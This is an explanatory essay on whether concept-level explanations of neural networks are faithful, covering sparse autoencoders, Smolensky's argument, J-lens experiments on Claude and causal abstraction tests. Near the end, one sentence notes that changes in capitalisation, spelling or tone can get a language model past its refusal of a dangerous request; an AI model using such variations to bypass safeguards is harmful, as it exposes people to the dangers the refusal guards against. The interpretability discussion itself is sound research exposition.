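# Faithfulness of concept-level explanations of neural network behaviour

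## What would a faithful explanation of a network in concepts have to say?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so people have to study the trained network to learn how it works. They often give concept-level explanations, which describe the network's processing in the terms people themselves use for the task. Examples are that one part of the network detects Texas, or that a language model plans a rhyme before it writes the line. Such an explanation is faithful to the degree that its claims about the network's processing are true.

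A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The two firms are locked in a bidding", a model might add "war". One explanation would list every number the model computed to produce that word. The list would be accurate and complete, but nobody could read it. Another explanation is that the model detected business rivalry, and this led it to output "war". This is easy to understand but may be false, because the model may have merely stored "bidding war" as two words that go together. Either process would produce the same output, so the output alone cannot show which one occurred.

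### Units, layers and transformers

A network consists of units, each of which carries a single number. To compute that number, the network multiplies each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights, $b$ the offset and $\sigma$ the function, which in many networks just turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets, which then stay fixed while the inputs and results change with every text. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input, and the arithmetic that produces it has no terms for concepts such as firms or wars.

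Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. From then on it keeps one running list for every token position, known as the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions: at "bidding", the model computes how much weight each earlier token should get and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of what those positions hold. Then a small block of ordinary units, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position by itself and adds its result. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the list $x$ at one position into

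$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. In the example, "war" gets a high probability.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that they take to stand for something. A direction gives each unit a fixed weight, which can be negative, and the strength of the feature is how much of that direction an activation contains.

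The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network under study. Write $h$ for an activation of $d$ numbers. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn $h$ into a longer list $z$ of $m$ coefficients, and the function $\sigma$ cuts negative values to zero. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary. Each of its $m$ columns is one direction in the space of activations, a candidate feature, and the matching coefficient in $z$ fixes how much of it goes into the mixture. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training looks for the matrices and offsets that make the following as small as possible:

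$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. The squared term measures how far the copy is from the original. The penalty $\Omega(z)$, often the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, grows as the autoencoder uses more of its dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

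The training objective of a sparse autoencoder has one term that rewards accurate copies of activations and another that rewards sparse codes. Neither term involves concepts or what the network goes on to do with the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that whether the learned directions match structure in the model is a separate question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) observes that training a sparse autoencoder also assumes that features lie along straight directions and that few are active at once. A bigger dictionary does not remove the difficulty, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it may copy activations better while splitting one human concept across several features.

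The output is a set of unnamed directions, or features. A person or, more often, another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a short description of what they have in common. Concepts enter the explanation through this description, which is called the feature label.

### True, convincing, useful, complete

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. If an engineer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains it on explanations that people wrote, its sentences will sound like good human reasons, but nothing in the training ties them to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of it.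 They conclude that human ratings should play no part in a test of faithfulness. Raters who could tell whether the explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need it explained.

An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights always misrepresent what the model relied on.

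An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes them. For example, a lookup table and long multiplication both return 56 for 7 × 8, but a description of one would be false of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate states also agree. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the states it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) has since adopted this definition. The definition is demanding for explanations in words, because a statement like "The model recognised business rivalry" gives no numbers to compare with an activation. Someone must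 first translate it into a claim about what the activation contains.

"Closely" also needs a definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes most work for still defining faithfulness informally, and its own definition specifies a family of interventions (deliberate changes to an input or an internal state) and a tolerance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a similar maxim, that one only ever interprets a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

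An explanation must also be complete, which means that it omits nothing the behaviour depends on. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a test that replaces every internal variable the explanation leaves out with a value drawn from a baseline distribution. If the named variables carry enough information, the behaviour persists. An explanation can pass this test and still contain redundant parts, but trimming it to the minimum may remove variables that matter only on rare inputs.

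Exactness, finally, means that what the explanation says holds without exceptions or a margin of error. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will achieve this. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition and must diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. They want researchers to grade faithfulness instead, by model and task or by region of the input space. Grading is sensible, but losing information does not by itself make an explanation wrong. "The train left at noon" omits the platform and the driver's name and can still be true. A description that omits detail is wrong only where it implies something false about the behaviour it covers. Whether descriptions in concepts can be both coarse and exact is therefore an empirical question, which the definition of "explanation" does not settle.

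### What a state responds to, what it contributes, how the process runs

A label such as "business rivalry" may describe which inputs activate the feature, what the feature contributes to the output, or, as shorthand, the whole process from the sentence to the word "war".

Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). A model's internal state consists of three numbers, which are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The rest of the model adds the last two numbers, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number separates A from B perfectly, so the label "detects A" is true of it, but the label "makes the model answer 1" is false because the output doesn't depend on that number. Raising the second number would raise the output, but it is zero on both inputs, so it plays no part in how the model tells them apart. The difference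 in output comes entirely from the third number.

That example is artificial and proves only that such gaps are possible, but real models have them too. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. Amplifying it promoted the concept of war in the model's output. "Business competition" is therefore a poor label for what the feature does, although it fairly describes what activates it. We can interpret the feature sensibly only by considering both its inputs and its effect, as one that promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in trade war, culture war or bidding war. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports milder mismatches, such as a feature that responds to text about eligibility for programmes and promotes the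 words "apply" and "file".

Some philosophers would call a pattern of activations a "representation" only if it passed several tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding (2023). The pattern must carry information about a property, the model must use that information in its task, and inserting the pattern when an input lacks the property must be able to make the model treat the input as if it had it. The leading number in the toy model carries the information, but the model does not use it.

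A correct account of what a feature responds to and contributes does not yet describe the process. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that many studies find a component with a causal effect on some behaviour without explaining what operation it performs or in what order things happen. They cite work on factual recall that located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but knowing the location did not mean that edits there would change the facts effectively. For the bidding war example, a process account would have to describe how information about "firms" and "bidding" reaches the final position, which features it activates at which layers, and how these combine to raise the score of "war". It would also have to specify the range of sentences to which the same account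 applies.

### The exact explanation that is always available

People want more from an explanation than faithfulness, which a trace of the computation already provides. For any network $f$ and input $x$ with output $y$, the trace records every multiplication, sum and intermediate result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. It is complete, and it perfectly meets their standard of explanatory faithfulness because its intermediate states are the model's own.

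The trace is also far too long to read. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has about 124 million weights and performs on the order of a hundred million multiplications per token. At one multiplication a second, a reader would need more than three years to check a single word. Even then, a reader who had checked the trace for "bidding" would learn nothing directly about a sentence with "trade" in its place. The weights themselves cover every input, but they are no easier to understand. Making the explanation shorter would not be enough either, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file compresses its contents without helping anyone understand them.

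It is easy to describe a network exactly, and easy to write readable sentences about it. It is less clear whether one description can do both, using concepts as its terms and steps that hold without exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are hopeful. They argue that a network could hardly predict new cases as well as the best ones do unless it had learned real structure, and that a faithful explanation should match this structure. Their argument gives a reason to expect some kind of structure, but a much weaker reason to expect structure in concepts that people have. They allow that networks may depend on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp, and they only conjecture that everything important in a network is humanly understandable. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already taken the opposite view for one large class of behaviour. He held that intuitive processing, which produces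 skilled behaviour without conscious rule-following, has no complete and precise description in concepts, only approximate ones.

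## Do transformers fit the assumptions of Smolensky's argument?

Smolensky's argument rests on three assumptions. A network's units obey exact but nonlinear equations, each concept is a pattern spread over many units, and this pattern shifts with context, so that "coffee" in a cup differs a little from "coffee" in a can. If so, exact laws have to refer to the individual units, and laws stated in terms of the patterns hold only approximately. Transformers also consist of nonlinear units with exact equations, so they meet at least the first assumption. But they differ from the networks of 1988 in how they reach an answer, how they move information and where they store it.

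### Layers, attention and addition

Many networks of the 1980s produced an answer by repeatedly updating their units, which influenced one another, until the activity stopped changing. One could then describe the final state as the one that best fitted a large set of soft constraints, without tracing how the network reached it. A transformer instead runs a fixed number of layers for each token. This difference doesn't affect the central step of the argument, which depends on nonlinear equations and not on equilibrium. If anything, it slightly strengthens the conclusion, because the ready-made description in terms of best fit is no longer available.

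Layers can do some of the settling, though. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models. In one experiment they replaced the starting list of numbers for a country name with a mixture of two countries' lists. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly as they changed the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. So the model does commit to one reading of an ambiguous input, but it does this across layers rather than over time, and the state it ends in is not guaranteed to be stable.

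Attention is a bigger change. In the simplest networks of 1988, the weights between units stayed fixed while the network ran. In a transformer, how strongly one position influences another depends on the text. Each position $t$ has a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, which the model computes by multiplying the activation there by trained matrices. Up to one more matrix, the attention step adds

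$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The product of a query and a key fixes the weight $\alpha_{ts}$, which then multiplies a value. A position can therefore fetch material from wherever a key matches its query, whatever the material happens to be. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, liken this to memory addressing, the way in which conventional programs look things up.

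This weakens the argument, because it gives the network an operation that symbolic programs depend on. But the weights never reach zero, so the result can be very close to a lookup but not exactly one. If one key scores 5 points higher than its only competitor after scaling, it gets 99.3% of the weight and the competitor gets 0.7%.

The residual stream seems to be a bigger problem for Smolensky's argument, because he conceded that purely linear networks can be described exactly in terms of concepts. Suppose a layer computes $x' = Wx$, and an invertible matrix $P$ converts unit activities into concept strengths, $z = Px$. Then $z' = PWP^{-1}z$, which is an exact law in terms of concepts alone. Addition can also be expressed in concept strengths, since $P(x + a) = Px + Pa$. The stream is a running sum, so we can calculate exactly how much each layer contributed to a given direction.

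However, the layers do not compute their additions linearly. If a layer applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each unit, the law becomes $z' = P\,\sigma(WP^{-1}z)$, and anyone who uses it has to go back to the individual units to apply $\sigma$. Each layer's addition can be tracked exactly, but the argument still applies to the computation inside the layer.

Nonlinearity alone is not enough for the argument, however. Suppose a unit computes $\sigma(p + q - 1)$, where $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero and $p$ and $q$ are the strengths of two concepts. If $p$ and $q$ can only be 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. No sum of separate effects gives that result, yet "both concepts are present" describes the unit exactly. Nonlinearity means that an exact translation into concepts is no longer guaranteed, but one may still exist. The argument also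 depends on concepts being spread out, graded and variable.

### Overlapping directions and the trouble with coffee

A $d$-dimensional space can fit at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap, which works because few features are active at once. For example, two units can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If one feature is active at strength 1, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two features are active at strength 1, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1.

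Real models have far more dimensions. Two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space overlap by about 0.014, where 1 means identical, so interference is small as long as few features are active. Superposition supports Smolensky's view of units and explains why a single unit would lack conceptual meaning, because it takes part in many features at once. It also adds a source of inexactness that does not depend on context, since a correct reading of one feature can become less accurate as other features become active.

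The linear representation hypothesis is a stronger claim. In one common version, every concept $c$ has its own vector $e(c)$, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. This agrees with the 1988 view that concepts are patterns rather than units, but it conflicts with the coffee example, because $e(\text{coffee})$ would be the same in every sentence. A weaker version is compatible with Smolensky if the vectors for different uses of "coffee" share one part and differ in another that depends on context. We therefore need evidence of how large the shared part is and whether the model relies on it.

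Much of the older evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off an activation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain why this evidence is weak. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it. Tests that change the activation give stronger evidence.

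Gurnee and colleagues ran such tests with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change there alters the final layer at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, and a matrix of derivatives records by how much. The lens is the average of these matrices over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

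Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. Each direction, on average, inclines the model to say its token now or later. The averaging makes the direction for "France" the same in every context, so it is a good test of the strong version of the hypothesis.

They replaced the France component of the activation with a China component of equal size, using the same swap in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Each time, the model answered as if the prompt had been about China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the right new answer the model's first choice in 76 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. The failures mostly involved concepts whose direction was only weakly present before the swap, so either the model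 handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

A fixed direction that works across several unrelated questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing stays constant across contexts, but a success rate of 40 to 53% is far from an exact law. In a further experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's vector for a concept into a part that a few J-lens directions could rebuild, which accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Whether the remainder changes with context is unknown, because they took each vector from a single kind of prompt, a request to tell them about the concept.

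Some features are also curved or need several dimensions, which the simplest version of the hypothesis does not allow. Even if every concept has its own straight direction, adding the directions ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. A network that relied only on such sums could not tell the two sentences apart, but transformers can.

### Slots, variables and templates

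In a single shared pattern, "cats" and "dogs" are active together, so something has to mark which one does the chasing. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, so the token positions might serve as slots. If they did, a large part of the network's state would be discrete, labelled items, and the case for approximation would be weaker.

Smolensky had already worked out how one pattern could keep track of order. In 1987 he proposed the tensor product representation, which pairs each element of a structure (a filler) with its position in the structure (a role). Filler and role each have a vector, and multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a matrix for the pair. The matrices for all the pairs are then added:

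$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "Cats chase dogs" becomes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "Dogs chase cats" becomes the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The matrices differ, so word order is preserved. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent, one can recover exactly which word fills each role. Smolensky knew this when he published his argument, so the fact that networks can bind words to roles does not refute him.

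Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, asked how a transformer could follow a template that first appears in its prompt. For example, a prompt might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then give "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". They also used templates made of random symbols, so that the network could not rely on the meanings of words. A network that can learn from one example that "twice x" becomes "x x" should also learn that "thrice x" becomes "x x" if the example shows that instead.

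They wrote a program for this task and compiled it into a network, so they knew what every connection was for. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream. One stage labels the symbols in the prompt, for instance by which part of the template they belong to, and another writes the answer. A query specifies certain labels, attention finds the earlier position whose key matches them, and the value from that position sets new variables or supplies the symbol to copy. Each layer carries out one rule of the form "if these variables have these values, write this". Rules of this kind can in principle compute anything a computer can.

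Variables and rules describe this network exactly, so a network close to a transformer can have an exact symbolic description. But Smolensky and colleagues got this result by leaving out the MLP blocks and replacing ordinary attention, whose soft weights make lookup approximate, with a discrete kind. They also stress that their work concerns what such networks can compute, not what training produces. Trained transformers do contain a related mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token. It then raises the probability of the token that followed, whereas the compiled network copies that token with certainty.

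McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, examined this question in trained models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They assumed a set of fillers and roles for each task, fitted vectors for them so that a tensor product formula reproduced the network's activations as closely as possible, and then replaced the real activations with the formula's output. If the network still answers correctly, the formula has captured the information the network needs for the task. In small networks that reverse lists of letters, a formula whose roles counted positions from both ends kept at least 99.98% of answers correct, while one that ignored order did very badly.

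They then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced its activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. With roles suited to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. They could also edit a single pair. For the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object and added it as a modifier of the subject, and the model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

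McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula, to test whether it merely stores each pair, such as "C in third place", as a separate item. A formula with no system for combining letters and places would have to guess where the leftover letters go, and would get three of them right one time in six. The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks and tasks, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

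Their edits also show that token positions are fairly good slots for the identity of words, which weakens Smolensky's argument. Changing which word occupies a role worked almost as well when they edited only that word's position. Structure, however, is spread over many positions, much as Smolensky would expect. Changing a word's role worked much less well unless they also edited the other positions that carried traces of it.

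The formula is also relevant to the coffee example, because it gives a word the same vector in every role. Its success suggests that a word's contribution is stable across grammatical positions. But the test sentences came from simple grammars and mostly described people such as doctors, tourists and lawyers interacting. The meaning of "doctor" is unlikely to change much between such sentences, so they are not a fair test of the coffee example.

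McCoy and colleagues read their results as support for limitivism, their name for the view Smolensky defended in 1988 that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realise them only approximately. They point out that 90.3% is well short of 100%. This is weak evidence, because the shortfall could equally come from a slightly wrong choice of roles or a poor fit. The same shortfall would appear if there were an exact symbolic account in other terms.

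McCoy and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a whole sentence from the model's activation at the full stop. For complex sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it got 71% exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the formula's imitations, although it was trained without the imitations. They conclude that the activation contains a symbolic structure in imperfect form and that the formula supplies a clean version. This is more persuasive, because a poor fit should have made the decoder worse. But the formula could be removing other information that the model uses, rather than noise, and that information could make a small decoder less accurate. In that case the symbolic description would be accurate about one part of the activation and leave out the rest.

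A true symbol system would also apply its rules to new combinations. Networks often fail to do this. Some that were trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may build systematic structure only for the combinations it covers. If so, the explanation "the network combines any word with any role" would be true only of those combinations.

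### Written reasoning and the silent workspace

Smolensky's claim covers intuitive processing but not the work of what he called the conscious rule interpreter, which follows rules stated in language one step at a time. Written step-by-step reasoning is the obvious counterpart in a language model. The steps consist of words, and each word goes back into the model as input for the next. The comparison works fairly well, since Smolensky also thought that intuitive processing carries out the individual steps of rule-following.

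There may also be a silent counterpart. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, many specialised brain processes run outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-lens directions play a similar role in Claude. Their J-space is the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of these directions. About 25 directions are active in it at any moment, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and some of the findings came in response to their questions.

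One set of experiments tested intermediate steps that the model does not write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model answered 6. On 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers did, which is evidence against the possibility that it worked because the "ant" direction contained a bit of "6". The method also works on plans. The model completed a couplet with "the coming fight", but when the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" early in the line, it wrote "morning light".

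The researchers then looked for tasks that do not depend on the J-space. They gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who looked only at the lens would have wrongly concluded that the model used it to continue the passage.

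In another test, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model clearly keeps track of line length in both cases, but a description with explicit numbers fits only the second case well and is hard to justify for the first.

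Finally, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, judgments of grammar and multiple-choice questions, but it fell to near zero on questions that needed two steps when the removal was heaviest. On mathematical word problems, performance held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results. Anthropic says in its summary that the model does not use the J-space for most of what it does, including speaking fluently and using correct grammar.

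The division resembles Smolensky's in that a small part uses nameable concepts and a much larger part handles grammar and fluency without them. Concept-level explanations should therefore do better on flexible, multi-step tasks than on ordinary text prediction. But the two divisions sort some tasks differently. Performance on translation and sonnet writing also collapsed without the J-space, though a skilled translator would hardly describe most of that work as following rules. The lens can also only find concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so the real division may differ from the one it shows.

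The J-space also does not interpret rules. "Spider" may be represented there between two steps, but the model gets from the spider to its eight legs by recalling a fact in a single step, which Gurnee and colleagues class as an automatic task. The explanation "it thought of a spider, then recalled the number of legs" names the intermediate result correctly, but each step is still an intuitive leap. If Smolensky is right, these leaps have no exact concept-level description.

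### Symbols in the problem and in the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to suggest another place for exact symbolic accounts. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. For example, aerodynamics explains why flight is possible, while feathers and muscles explain how a bird does it.

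Many cognitive scientists argued that people must think in symbols because they combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Griffiths and colleagues reply that neural networks now show similar abilities, so these abilities alone are poor evidence that a mechanism uses symbols. They add that these networks learned from text, code and mathematics, which symbolic systems generated. A grammar or a logic can thus describe the problem correctly while the network only approximates the solution.

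This view matches Smolensky's on the mechanism and keeps a secure role for symbolic descriptions elsewhere. It also suggests caution about explaining a network in concepts, because a rule of grammar that a model obeys in every test may describe only what training rewarded. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation would then have behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness.

But the division between problem and mechanism now looks less clear than it did in 2025. Griffiths and colleagues wrote that support for symbols at the algorithmic level would need new evidence, such as a better understanding of how networks implement them. The edits by McCoy and colleagues a year later are evidence of that kind, and McCoy is an author of both papers. If moving "polite" from one role to another inside a model's activations changes its answer, the model's mechanism includes something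 like roles.

An account of the problem also does little to explain errors. Griffiths and colleagues note that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. A symbolic description of the task does not distinguish the two versions of the request, so only a description of the mechanism could explain why the model responds to them differently.

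## How can one test whether a concept-level description is exact?

McCoy and colleagues edited a word's role inside a language model, and the output changed as they predicted in about nine cases out of ten. The theory of causal abstraction defines an exact description, including which edits' effects it must predict correctly, and we need such a definition to say what a perfect score would have proved.

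### Two models and a map

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs and units. A concept-level description is a second causal model with far fewer variables, such as whether the subject is plural. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the equations for the others unchanged.

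Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relate a low-level model $L$ to a high-level model $H$ through a map $\tau$, which translates every state of $L$ into a state of $H$. The map also determines which interventions correspond. Fixing some units counts as setting a high-level variable to a value if the network states that remain possible translate into exactly those high-level states in which the variable has that value. Write $\omega(i)$ for the high-level counterpart of a network intervention $i$. If both models receive the same input $u$, the description is exact when

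$$\tau\big(L(u, i)\big) = H\big(u, \omega(i)\big)$$

for every input and every allowed intervention. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the description, and both routes must lead to the same state.

A unit might receive three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 1 if its concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and fire when $0.6a + 0.5b + 0.3c$ is at least 0.75. Someone proposes the rule that it fires when at least two of the three concepts are present. One concept alone contributes at most 0.6 and any two contribute at least 0.8, so the rule is correct on all eight inputs, although it ignores the weights.

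The rule becomes a causal model with an inner step if it first counts how many of $a$ and $b$ are present and then adds $c$. The matching quantity in the network is the partial sum $0.6a + 0.5b$. The map translates 0 into a count of 0, both 0.5 and 0.6 into 1, and 1.1 into 2. This discards the difference between 0.5 and 0.6, so the rule is exact only if that difference never matters.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't specify where in the network a high-level variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, divides the network's variables into separate groups. Each high-level variable has its own group, which the map uses to determine its value, and one further group may remain unused.

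### Swapping states between inputs

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this definition into an experiment. They wrote down a candidate causal model, looked for places in the network that might hold its variables, and tested each place with an interchange intervention. In this intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the state at the chosen place with the state that a different input, the source, produced there. The network then finishes its computation.

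One illustration is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, perhaps by computing $x + y$ first. If it does, replacing the partial sum from the base input (1, 2, 3) with the one from the source input (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and passes the same test at the place that holds $z$, the description is an exact constructive abstraction of the network.

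The three-input unit has 8 × 8 = 64 such swaps of the partial sum. For example, with base (0, 0, 1) and source (1, 0, 0), the unit receives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and fires, which matches the rule because the count is 1 + 1 = 2. With the threshold at 0.75, the unit matches the rule on all 64 swaps. If the threshold is 0.85 instead, $b$ and $c$ together contribute only 0.8, so the unit does not fire, although under the rule it should. The mismatch occurs whenever the source has $b$ without $a$ (two inputs) and the base has $c$ (four inputs), so 8 swaps fail and 56 of 64 match. The share of swaps that match, here 87.5%, is the interchange intervention accuracy.

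Swaps can expose errors that ordinary testing misses. With threshold 0.85, the rule is wrong on one ordinary input, (0, 1, 1). If nobody tests that input, the rule is right on the other seven, but 3 of the 49 swaps among them fail because putting the state from (0, 1, 0) into a run where $c$ is present recreates the untested case. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example of a small network that should output "true" only when both its inputs are true. The network is right on all four inputs but fails 6 of 32 swaps (81.25% accuracy). A training update on swapped states raises this accuracy to 100% without changing the network's behaviour. Two networks can therefore behave identically even though the same description is exact for only one of them.

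In a large network a concept rarely has units to itself. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore swaps directions. It multiplies the activations from base and source, $h_b$ and $h_s$, by a rotation matrix $R$, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

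$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(Rh_s)_{1 \dots k},\ (Rh_b)_{k+1 \dots d}\big]$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the outputs that the description predicts, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. According to the paper, a perfect score is unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, so accuracy serves as a measure of partial success. However, the training searches for whichever directions make the description look right.

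### How wrong is a description that is nearly right?

Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the results of the two routes and take the maximum over all inputs and allowed interventions. If this maximum is at most $\alpha$, the description is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction, and $\alpha = 0$ means that the description is exact.

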